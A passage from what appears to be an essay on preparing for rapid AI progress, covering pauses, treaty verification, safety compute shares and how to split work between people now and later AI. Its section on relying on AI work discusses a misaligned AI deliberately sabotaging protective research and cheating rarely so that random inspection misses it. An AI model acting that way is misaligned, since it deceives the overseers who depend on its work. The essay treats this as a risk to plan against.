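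Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block unsafe models. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay, that smaller experiments would continue, and that only a law could make every company comply. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

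Less than a year after Cotra's interview, chief executives were proposing to slow AI and presidents' advisers had to discuss it. If she meant that powerful people would need years from that point to become familiar with the idea, she was too pessimistic. Counting from the letter of March 2023, however, the idea took more than three years to reach them, which fits her estimate well. Her full proposal also included using the computing power for protective work, but the September announcements promised only talks and a channel for incidents.

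Her estimate has held up better on the harder part, agreement between governments. By early December, neither country had accepted a binding limit on AI progress. Planners should therefore estimate separately how long it will be before people take an idea seriously and how long before governments commit to it. A serious incident can apparently shorten the first to a few months, but there is no evidence yet that it does the same for the second.

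### Make an agreement possible to check

Leaders may suddenly want a deal but have no way to tell whether the other side is keeping it. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

Verifying an AI agreement requires both tools and consent, and people can start building the tools before anyone has agreed to use them. As an invented example, suppose an agreement to slow AI needs 12 months to win political support, 12 months of talks and 6 months for ratification. Engineers need 18 months to build and test the monitoring equipment, and neither country will ratify the agreement until the equipment works. If the engineers wait until the talks end to start, ratification will come at least a year later than if they start at once.

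| | Engineers wait for political support | Engineers start now |
|---|---|---|
| Political support takes 12 months | 36 months | 30 months |
| An incident produces support within 3 months | 27 months | 24 months |

In the bottom row, the incident saves nine months of persuasion, but the countries still need more than two years if the engineers waited. Even if AI cut the talks from 12 months to one, the figures in that row would stay the same because the equipment would still take 18 months, so only faster engineering would help. After 2026, planners should take the bottom row seriously. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter seems to be based on similar reasoning, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the letter's aim as a verifiable brake.

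Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Even if countries declared the 99% of relevant computing power that Kokotajlo's team thinks is in large data centres, the other 1% might become dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about two years, so a training run that takes 10% of the world's relevant computing power today would then take only 1%. A secret project could do it with hidden chips. A slowdown might also slow the research that makes training more efficient, but that research would be hard to monitor. Countries would have to keep finding more of the hidden chips, or accept that the agreement would give them only a few years.

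One of the bills that Amodei supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. It is meant to enforce export restrictions, but similar technology could help verify a treaty. China may distrust such technology. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. A tracking system that American companies designed to keep chips out of China is a poor basis for an agreement with China unless Chinese engineers can examine it and help redesign it, which could take longer than building it.

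It is even harder to check what the chips are being used for. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggested that companies might sign a contract to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none of them lost ground to the others. Cotra thought this would probably break competition law. A government could require it instead, but auditors would have to ask every team leader what they were working on, and lawmakers would have to define safety research. That would be hard, because a method that lets a model learn from fewer examples might help with alignment and also make the next model more dangerous. Cotra said such a rule would need regulators with very deep technical knowledge, whom governments don't currently have.

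A limit on the total computing power used in a training run would be easier to check than a promise about the run's purpose. But it would also block more of the useful work, including some safety research that needs large models.

Governments will need inspectors in either case, and training them takes years. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei's November proposals would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Even without a treaty, these evaluators would learn how AI companies work and where they could hide things. Some could later become treaty inspectors or train others.

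AI might reduce the need to reveal secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that exchange confidential information, agree on a deal and then forget everything else. An AI inspector could similarly read a data centre's records and report only whether the centre had broken the rules. Two countries that used such an inspector would both have to trust it, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built. They could start now by building a simple inspector together and trying to deceive it in a test data centre that holds nothing secret.

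### Write rules that people can change

Early rules can lock in mistakes because the people who write them don't know what AI will look like. A precedent that lasts 60 years will preserve bad ideas as well as good ones. The EU's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for these models during negotiations. If the law had passed quickly, it would not have covered the systems that soon mattered most.

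This objection is strong against detailed, permanent rules, but much weaker against rules that people must review or that apply only under certain conditions. The EU Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, then in three years a model as capable as one that just reaches this limit today will need about 27 times fewer operations, far below the limit. The Act lets the Commission change the figure without a new law, which solves much of the problem as long as the Commission acts in time.

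MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest conditional limits on claiming resources in space, which would begin only after an intelligence explosion had started or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. People who doubt that either will happen give up very little by agreeing. They also propose a trigger point for recognising that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without one, people may get used to each small advance and never agree that something serious is happening.

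Governments should choose an independent evaluator and a method for measuring whether the trigger has been reached before any company is near it. Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads, 26% in August, came from its own models. A company that would have to slow down at 50% has an obvious incentive to report a number just below that.

Governments also need to ratify the response in advance. If Claude's share kept rising as fast as it did between February and August, it would reach 50% around February 2027. Leading research isn't quite the same as automating researchers' labour, and the rate could easily change, but governments that waited until then to start negotiating would have lost time they could have used to prepare.

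Amodei's proposed waiting period is a fairly limited rule of this sort. It would stop companies from using a powerful new model to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, companies could use each new model to build the next only about four times a year, however fast the research became. The wait would matter much less if each model took a year to build anyway, so the rule would be a small burden if progress turned out to be slow. A company could get around part of it by continuing its research with older models, so lawmakers would have to monitor how well those worked.

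Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar argues that slowing down isn't enough if the result is still an AI that people can't control. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A permanent ban would also be hard to reverse if researchers later found a safe way to proceed, but a temporary ban may expire before they find one.

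If an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI ended on a fixed date, both countries would have reason to prepare for a race starting the next day. The expiry date would also give each side another chance to demand concessions, as the end of their trade truce on 10 January 2027 does. It would be safer for the agreement to continue unless both countries decide to end it, with a joint body reviewing the technical limits every six months. The treaty would then need to settle only who sits on that body, what its inspectors may see, and what happens when they find a violation.

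## Make later AI help available where it would be weak or out of reach

The officials who review a treaty's technical limits every six months will need expert advice. Later AI could supply it, but only if it is good at policy by then, governments let their officials use it, and the officials have reason to trust its advice. People can start working on all three conditions now. They would then be preparing AI to do the tasks it is worst at, instead of doing those tasks in advance themselves.

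The main benefit of this work is getting AI help sooner. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes work on "automated macrostrategy", AI that can reason about the biggest choices society will face, and suggests that early work might bring this forward by three to six months. If crunch time lasts twelve months, that is a quarter to a half of it.

### Teach AI the neglected skills

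AI lags in policy and philosophy partly because nobody has an answer key. Experts can make a rough substitute by rating several thousand arguments for how well the reasoning supports the conclusion. Developers then train a model to predict the ratings, and that model can score another AI's arguments during training, much as a program scores code.

Oesterheld and colleagues have already compiled a set of conceptual arguments with ratings from thoughtful people. Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times as many ratings. If training needed 50,000 ratings at 15 minutes each, the rating would take 12,500 hours, or about a year of full-time work for six people.

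A hundred experts could do the same work in a little over three weeks, so a rich organisation might reasonably leave the rating until crunch time. Finding a hundred good judges and getting them to agree on what to reward would take longer. Later models will also make different mistakes, so many of the arguments experts rate today may be of little use by then. A panel of judges who have practised together may therefore be more useful than a very large dataset.

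An AI trained this way may learn to please the judges instead of reasoning well. Forethought suggests recruiting graduate students in fields such as philosophy, and building tests that separate good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness and avoiding taboo conclusions. A test might place a serious error in the middle of a well-written argument for a popular policy. Such tests would also let a planner see when AI had become good enough to use.

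Well-defined questions help too. "Which of these 40 clauses conflict with existing competition law?" is a much better task for an AI than "What should the government do about AI?", because nobody could tell whether an answer to the second question was right. A ministry could start collecting well-defined questions now, together with the answers its experts gave and what happened afterwards.

Developers can also improve the software around the model. This software might let an AI search a ministry's records, have a second copy criticise its draft, and record which objections turned out to matter. Forethought would like people to practise managing such systems before the best models arrive.

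Forecasting is probably the easiest of these areas to improve, because forecasts on old questions can be checked against known answers. Forethought proposes a public service that would give anyone a probability as good as a top forecaster's, and another that would work through the likely consequences of different decisions.

Forethought expects AI to help most in negotiations where there are too many possible compromises for people to search. A treaty with ten disputed issues and five options for each has 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million, possible packages. Given how much each side cares about each issue, an AI could score all of them quickly. But negotiators may misrepresent their priorities, and a package that scores well still has to pass a vote at home.

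Most items on Forethought's list are things that somebody could build. The impressive results so far come from areas where a score already existed, such as forecasting and small alignment experiments. It is still unclear whether expert ratings can help AI improve at policy the way automatic tests helped it improve at coding.

People can sometimes change the problem instead of the AI. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends working on problems that a few years of effort could change from hard to easy for AI to accelerate, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. Cotra similarly suggested to 80,000 Hours that if AI turns out to be very good at mathematics, funders could move money towards more mathematical safety research.

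### Use AI research to fill the gaps

Cotra suggests using crunch-time AI to develop the missing skills. It might build an AI that is good at moral philosophy or biodefence. She thinks specialised training would also be more worthwhile then, because the underlying models would be much more capable.

Early work is still necessary. An AI can be excellent at inventing training methods and still need people to show it what good moral philosophy looks like. If the examples and judges aren't ready, even an AI that does research very quickly may have to wait for people to provide them.

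The plan could still fail in Cotra's unlucky case, where AI is good at AI R&D and nothing else. If that AI found a way for the next generation to learn from less data, a small set of expert examples would be more useful, but superintelligence might arrive before anyone had time to train an AI to give careful policy advice.

Planners can find out how well this works before crunch time. They could give AI agents a fixed budget to improve a small model at one neglected task, such as finding the weakest assumption in a policy paper, and have experts grade the result blind. If they repeated the test with each major AI release, they would see whether AI was getting better at closing gaps. Chen and colleagues' agents did something similar with ten alignment failures, each of which already had a set of tests.

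### Get access to the best systems

Cotra expects AI labour to be on sale at the start of crunch time. She thinks the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other, which would force them to keep selling good models to satisfy customers and investors. She is much less certain about what happens next. If AI speeds up research to, say, ten years of progress per calendar year, a one-month lead equals ten months of ordinary progress, and a company that far ahead might prefer to keep its best system for its own research.

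This was already happening to some extent in 2026. Anthropic's restrictions kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Claude Fable 5 in the role of a researcher, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended partly on models that outsiders couldn't use. The restrictions were limited, and customers could still buy Fable 5 for plenty of other work. But they show that a strong model may be on sale without the ability a particular team needs.

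Biodefence teams are likely to have this problem, because an AI that can design a vaccine may also know a lot about designing a virus. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have access to superintelligent advice, but not to dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. That line will be very hard to draw in biology. A team could start now by asking AI companies which checks its staff and premises would have to pass for it to get the unrestricted version.

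Forethought recommends getting AI companies to promise priority access to future models, and computing providers to promise future capacity. A useful contract would specify how soon after internal use the team gets a new model, how much of it the team can run, and what happens if the company suspends it for safety reasons. The contract might still fail, because a company that expected to become the most powerful organisation in the world might not worry about being sued.

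Price can also put AI help out of reach, because the newest systems could become far more expensive in crunch time. Older abilities become cheap very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the price of performance at least as good as GPT-3.5's fell about 500-fold in less than three years. A team that can manage with last year's AI therefore has little to worry about on price.

Cotra was thinking mainly about foundations. At the time, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries, and she thought most of that money might go to AI labour within a few years. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents in Anthropic's April alignment experiment used about $18,000 of computing power over 800 hours, or about $22.50 an hour. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 22,000 working years of 2,000 hours each, or about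 4,400 if the price rose fivefold.

Foundations can protect themselves by owning assets that gain value when computing becomes more expensive. Cotra suggests shares in companies such as Nvidia or, in the extreme case, chips that the foundation normally rents out but uses itself in crunch time. The table shows how much AI labour a foundation could buy, compared with today, if its investments tracked the price of computing exactly.

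| Share of the fund in these investments | If the price rises fivefold | If the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200% |
| Half | 60% | 150% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The hedge loses money when computing gets cheaper, but the foundation then needs less money. Real investments won't follow the price that closely, though. Nvidia's shares could fall because of a new competitor or an export ban even as AI labour became more expensive. Chips go out of date, and Cotra points out that their owner would still need a deal to run the latest models on them. If the company that makes the models won't sell at any price, no investment helps.

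Foundations may also be too slow to spend the money. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually found a grant and then two to four layers of managers considered it. Cotra thought this would be the wrong process for a billion-dollar decision. Wiblin imagined that he would hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A foundation could reduce that risk by approving spending in stages, in advance. For instance, it could agree to fund a $10 million trial once AI work passes blind review in one field, and to spend ten times as much if the trial succeeds.

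Cotra worries that the foundation could make this mistake if AI became superb at mathematics and some kinds of manufacturing but remained poor at grantmaking. Its staff would see little improvement in their own work and conclude that it was too early to spend.

### Prepare governments to use it

Cotra compares the likely future of regulation to officials with horses and buggies trying to regulate companies with fast cars. AI companies use their newest systems immediately, while many small rules slow governments down. Suppose a ministry takes nine months to approve a model. If each calendar year brought ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, the model would be the equivalent of seven and a half years out of date by the time staff could use it.

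MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments revise or waive some of their requirements and negotiate confidentiality agreements that cover future models. A government could approve a supplier and a secure computer system once, then run a short set of tests on each new version of the model. A new version might behave differently in ways that the short tests miss, so it would be sensible to start it on low-risk work and give it secret documents only later.

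Staff also need practice before the advice matters. They could take past decisions, give an AI only what officials knew at the time, and compare its advice with what happened. They would have to choose decisions made after the model's training data ends, because otherwise that data might include the outcome. Officials who had done this fifty times would have a much better idea of when to overrule the AI.

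Ministers may still ignore good AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology. They might choose an AI in the same way, and a company could easily sell them one that always agreed with them. Governments could decide now that an official adviser must give the strongest case against the minister's preferred option. That rule would be easier to agree on before anyone knows which ministers' plans it will affect.

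### Decide when to rely on its work

A misaligned AI might do protective work badly on purpose. Cotra thinks this risk extends well beyond alignment research and biodefence. Such an AI would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because people who reasoned better might realise it was misaligned.

An AI with good intentions may also write a persuasive policy paper with a mistake that nobody notices. Better alignment would remove the motive for sabotage, but it would not prevent this kind of error. People would still need a way to check the work, and they are least able to check it in the areas where AI is hardest to train.

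Random inspection is good at finding common mistakes, but it can easily miss an AI that cheats rarely, and such an AI could cheat where it matters most. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 software repairs and experts have time to inspect 50 of them, chosen at random. If 10 repairs contain a deliberate flaw, the experts have about a 40% chance of looking at even one of those 10. If the AI has sabotaged only the most important repair, the chance that they look at it is 5%.

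How far people can rely on an AI therefore depends on the task as well as on the AI. Researchers can test a vaccine in a trial, whoever designed it. A government that follows bad advice about a treaty may not find out for ten years. Planners could use AI heavily for work like vaccine design. For work like treaty advice, they could limit it to supporting tasks where people can check each point for themselves, such as finding contradictions or listing objections.

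Automated monitoring can cover more than people can. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate of how much extra computing power its new monitoring uses. If every job needs 20% more computing power, a fixed supply of chips does about a sixth less work. That is far cheaper than paying people to read everything, though the figure doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches.

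People disagree about what to learn in the meantime. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* thinks that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on methods for overseeing AI instead, since better oversight would help with everybody's problems. Someone replied that we can't tell how much oversight has achieved, because nobody can scientifically estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Another commenter says they get useful answers from language models only on subjects they almost understand already. If that remains true, a government will need experts who can recognise a bad answer, however good its monitoring is.

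Forethought also proposes an independent organisation to look for sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI models, and another to make deals with AIs that may be misaligned. The second would offer an AI rewards for admitting its real aims and helping with alignment. To make its promises believable, it would have a policy of never lying to AIs, and would very publicly make and honour small deals with them. A deal could still fail if the AI expected to gain more by waiting, or wanted something people couldn't safely give it.

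Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early AIs they don't fully trust. If they can't, the AIs might help only with further AI R&D. She hopes companies would have to disclose this quickly enough for governments to slow everything down. People would then have more time but have to do the protective work themselves, so it would be unwise to stop training human experts.

### How much AI labour goes to safety?

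Cotra worried most that companies wouldn't move enough AI labour to safety, and in her example only 0.1% of it went to safety work. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

That is 60 times the share in Cotra's example, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimate measures computing power rather than labour, covers a single week, and comes from Anthropic itself. Cotra was also describing what might happen later, when competition is at its worst.

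Since her interview, no company seems to have promised a share of its computing power for crunch time. OpenAI has an older pledge to give 20% of its computing power to long-term safety research. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' published policies, points out that the document containing the pledge doesn't specify how OpenAI measures computing power, what period the pledge covers or how anyone could verify it. OpenAI has since written that it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods meant to keep pace with AI's growing abilities, but it didn't give a figure.

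The trend may be going the wrong way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment of nine companies in which existential safety was the weakest category. The institute that did the assessment has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and four of the companies didn't answer its survey.

On 19 November, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asked companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Ptd puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 and cites a forecast that AI will surpass top human experts at about 210. By ptd's rough rule, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the commitment would begin about seven doublings after Astra and only one before AI surpassed the experts. Ptd admits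 that this isn't enough, but thinks companies might agree to it.

| Figure | What it refers to | Why it isn't the commitment Cotra wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its R&D computing power in one week | It records what happened and promises nothing |
| 20% | OpenAI's pledge on long-term safety research | The terms are too vague to check |
| 20% | The extra computing power for OpenAI's safety monitoring | It pays for monitoring, not for research |
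| 25% | ptd's proposal | It is one person's request to the companies |

A company can increase its safety labour even while giving safety a smaller share of its AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AIs the world can run grows about 25-fold every year. If a company's AI labour grew that fast while safety's share fell from 6% to 1%, the company could truthfully announce that its safety labour had roughly quadrupled, even though its other research had grown much faster.

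The extra computing power also has to be taken from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its supply among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In this model, taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also lengthens each stage of the risky period.

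In the model's standard case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same shift reduces it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend on assumptions about how much risk an extra hour of safety research removes, which nobody knows. Still, it is useful to know that in the model, committing to a share before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable, which is common in practice.

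Outsiders could hardly check such a commitment today. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence about the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that would help show whether automation is speeding up capabilities more than safety. Cotra wants separate figures for human labour, the AI that companies run internally and the effort they put into specialised training, because a company could look generous on one and neglect the others.

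She doubts that a large company can suddenly redirect most of its resources, so she would rather see the share spent on safety rise steadily as AI improves. A company could set the share at 10% when AI doubles the speed of its own research, 25% at five times the speed and 50% at ten times. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic has already reached the first step.

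## Divide effort between work for now and work left to later AI

A company can devote a larger share of its AI labour to safety as the AI improves, but a foundation or ministry has to plan before that AI exists. If its staff spend a year on a question that AI will soon answer better, they lose time they could have spent buying masks or training inspectors. If they leave the question to AI and the help never reaches them, nobody will have worked on it.

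### The case for leaving most questions

In February 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob argued in *Which questions can't we punt* that AI strategy researchers should leave many important questions alone for now. AI strategy is the study of how the arrival of advanced AI might go and what people should do about it, and it has more open questions than its researchers can handle. Once AI has multiplied the field's capacity a hundredfold, anything a person adds today will be a tiny part of the total. Today's work is therefore worth doing mainly if it informs a decision that people must make before then, or if it makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

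They would assume that a question about the later stages can wait unless someone gives a good reason it can't. They apply this to individual questions rather than whole fields, so most fields have some work for now and some for later.

| Field | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
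| AI safety | Making early systems reliable enough to trust with harder problems | Aligning superintelligence in a world otherwise like today's |
| Coups | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions that would oppose later ones | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible |
| Space | Useful concepts, coalitions and a rough survey of the issues | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
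| Deals with AIs | When AIs that can make deals might appear | Which aims would lead a misaligned AI to prefer a deal to sabotage |
| AI welfare | When AI systems might matter morally, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond when AIs report on their own states |

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob also want people to work now on basic concepts, such as which AI systems it makes sense to treat as single entities. They think AI may learn to do research within a given set of concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, already having good concepts would help people get more out of early, uneven AI.

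Some of their judgements are debatable. They expect deals about space to come only after AI can give much better strategic advice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements by around 2027. If governments negotiate that early, better advice in 2030 will come too late. The argument also applies best to work that is almost entirely thinking.

### How much value is lost

Replying in the comments, Ord agreed that the argument would work if people knew which questions would receive 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answers. But the AI might belong to a company that doesn't use it for this kind of research, it might be slow to improve at the necessary thinking, or people might need the answers sooner than they expected.

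Let *p* be the chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on a question as people can do now, and does it in time. For simplicity, Ord assumed that AI otherwise adds nothing noticeable. If the help comes, a unit of human work is worth about a hundredth of what it would have been worth without AI. On average, the unit therefore keeps this share of its value:

(1 − *p*) + 0.01*p*

At *p* = 50% the work keeps 50.5% of its value, and at *p* = 90% it keeps 10.9%. Both are close to 1 − *p*, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The rule becomes inaccurate only when *p* is near 100%. At *p* = 99%, the work keeps about 2% of its value, twice what the rule gives.

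Losing half the value often isn't enough to change a decision, because one person's best project can easily be more than twice as good as their second best. A mathematician might be four times as useful in alignment theory as in treaty verification if AI never helped with either. If AI certainly won't help with verification, the mathematician should stay in theory unless *p* for theory is above 75%. Ord therefore treats *p* as one factor in the choice of topic and doesn't think it should rule topics out.

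### From one project to a whole budget

Dividing a budget also requires an assumption about how quickly the value of extra work falls as more is done. Ord used the common assumption of logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same value. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40, so the next researcher adds half as much when there are already 20 as when there are 10.

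Suppose people do *x* units of work on a topic of importance *w*. Without AI's help, the value of the work is *w* ln *x*, and one more unit adds about *w*/*x*. There is a chance *p* that AI will make that unit almost worthless, so the expected gain from it is about:

(1 − *p*)*w*/*x*

If the next unit of effort would gain more in treaty work than in safety experiments, the planner should move a unit from experiments to treaties. Each move lowers the gain from further treaty work and raises the gain from further experiments. The planner should stop when the gain is the same for every kind of work, which happens when *x* is proportional to (1 − *p*)*w*.

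If topics are equally important, the effort on each should be proportional to 1 − *p*. A topic with a *p* of 50% gets half as much work as one that AI certainly won't take over, and a topic with a *p* of 90% gets a tenth as much. Even a tenth is more than the low-effort first attempt that Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob suggest for questions that can wait.

AI might also help a moderate amount, and Ord wasn't sure how best to allow for this. One way is to average over several possibilities. Under logarithmic returns, if AI multiplies the total work on a topic by *m*, the next unit of human work is worth 1/*m* as much. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI doesn't help, a 30% chance that it doubles the total and a 30% chance that it multiplies the total by 100. The unit is then worth, on average, 0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.3/100, or about 55%, of its value without AI help. The planner can use that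 figure in place of 1 − *p*.

### Plan for the case where help fails to come

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but disliked treating *p* as a discount on a project's value. He thought that if the work will matter only when AI help does not arrive, people should probably design it for that situation. For instance, a briefing on treaty verification should be written for a minister who has no good AI adviser.

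He expects those situations to be significantly worse than ones where the help arrives, but he isn't sure whether people today have more or less influence over them. The formula can include this if *w* is the value of the work when help fails. If *p* is 80% but the work would be worth three times the planner's original estimate without AI help, it keeps 0.2 × 3, or 60%, of that estimate instead of 20%.

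Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that people can make AI help more likely to arrive, and Ord strongly agreed that this could be important. If returns are logarithmic and there is an 80% chance that AI will multiply the work on a topic by 100, doubling the human work adds about 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14 times the topic's importance. Raising the chance of help from 80% to 85%, perhaps with an access contract, adds 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23 times its importance. The five-point increase is therefore worth more than doubling the human work, as long as returns stay logarithmic over a hundredfold increase, which nobody has tested.

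The two also disagreed about how high *p* can go. Ord thinks it can exceed 90% for some topics, but not many. Cotton-Barratt expects enormous progress in many areas, and thinks that once something useful becomes very easy, the chance that somebody will do it can exceed 90%. As an analogy, he said that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

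The disagreement matters a lot because a rise in *p* from 90% to 99% makes human work less than a fifth as valuable. Cotton-Barratt's example is convincing for questions that can't become urgent until the technology exists. But many questions can become urgent early, and even extremely capable AI could arrive too late for those. Small risks also add up. If lack of access, an early deadline and a missing ability each have an independent 5% chance of preventing AI from helping, *p* is only about 86%.

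### Work that improves later work

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

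Other work is better done early because it improves what people do afterwards. Ord's first example was "course setting", which means finding a better direction and switching to it. For example, a ministry buying the wrong kind of mask should find out before it has bought a million. People can also improve themselves or their organisations by learning a skill or gaining political influence, and they can recruit others, who may recruit more in turn. Ord guessed that setting a better course or producing growth could be worth ten times as much as the alternatives.

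The case for recruitment depends on having a lot of time. When Ord made it, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and that an hour of early movement-building might produce 100 hours of work later. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. A planner who expects crunch time by 2029 shouldn't count on a hundredfold return from recruitment. Course setting remains useful even if crunch time is near, because its benefits don't take decades to arrive.

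Ord still defends slow projects, because he thinks transformative AI could easily be more than ten years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and that transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best about half the time after they account for AI.

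That calculation covers only the risk of finishing too late. If there is also a 50% chance that AI will make the book unnecessary even if it appears in time, the book keeps 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of its value. Direct work on AI safety may also be worth more now than later because so few people do it. Ord thinks this can outweigh the risk of being late with a slower project. He told Wiblin that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favours a balanced mix.

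### Research that is getting cheaper

A spacecraft launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after a faster one launched in 2040. Around the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher applied the same reasoning to research code, and suggested assuming that the programming time for a project will halve every year. On that assumption, a project with 12 weeks of programming and 4 weeks of thinking would take 16 weeks if started now, but 7 weeks if started in two years. If nobody needs the result before then, the researcher should write the idea down and work on something else.

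The same researcher then reviewed five papers from 2024 and judged that about half were badly timed. A paper on how to steal part of a commercial language model was well timed, because security research usually loses value if it is delayed. Another paper reported a contest between people attacking and defending language models, but the contest platform took a lot of work to build and the models soon went out of date. A 56-page paper on whether AI forecasts are consistent might have been better as a quick 15-page one, since AI forecasters weren't yet good enough to make much use of it.

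This was one person's view of their own papers, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. Other teams could easily repeat the exercise, though.

Another safety researcher had a similar worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Later AI could probably do much of this work. If so, and if people don't need the results to use that AI safely, the work can wait. If they do need the results, they have to do the work first, even if AI would eventually be far better at it. It may also make sense to start with work that will be hard for AI, such as defining a good explanation of a model's behaviour, and leave AI to search for explanations that fit the definition.

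The researcher also gave two reasons not to wait too long. First, it is hard to develop concepts without running experiments, so some routine work has to happen now to support the difficult work. Second, nobody can reliably predict which research AI will automate first, so the mix of projects probably shouldn't differ much from what people would choose if they expected no AI help. Doing some of the work by hand may also teach people how to automate it.

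### Unfinished theories

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends research that people have no hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and decisions are. Even an incomplete theory could give later AI a direction to pursue, so people would need to rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

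This could break the rule that value falls to 1 − *p*, because the rule assumes that human work is only added to AI's. Suppose people have done 10 units of work on a theory and AI later does 1,000. If one more human unit is only added, it raises the total by about 0.1%. But if it makes all of the AI's work 1% more useful, it is worth 10 units. Early work can therefore keep its value, or even gain some, if it directs what comes later.

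One commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* pointed out that somebody has to choose to run the AI on the theory, so researchers may need to persuade the leaders of AI companies that the theory is promising. Another replied that outsiders will probably be able to buy access to nearly the best models and run them on the theory themselves. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, which would seem to make that less likely.

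Another commenter thought that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, the same reduction as a *p* of 90%. Theoretical work also takes time away from testing existing systems, and a mistaken theory could mislead later AI. Researchers also have an obvious reason to like an argument that lets them continue their existing work. They could test the argument by giving a current model their notes and checking whether it makes more progress with the notes than without them.

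Collecting data now may be a safer way to prepare for later AI than developing a theory. Research on ageing, for example, needs measurements of the same people over many years. An AI in 2035 could analyse those measurements very well, but it couldn't go back and take any that researchers missed in 2027.

### An example with 100 units

Suppose a foundation has 100 units of budget to divide among four kinds of work that nobody else funds. It scores the importance of each kind by estimating how much it would gain from doubling that work if AI never helped. The scores already allow for the chance that the work finishes too late.

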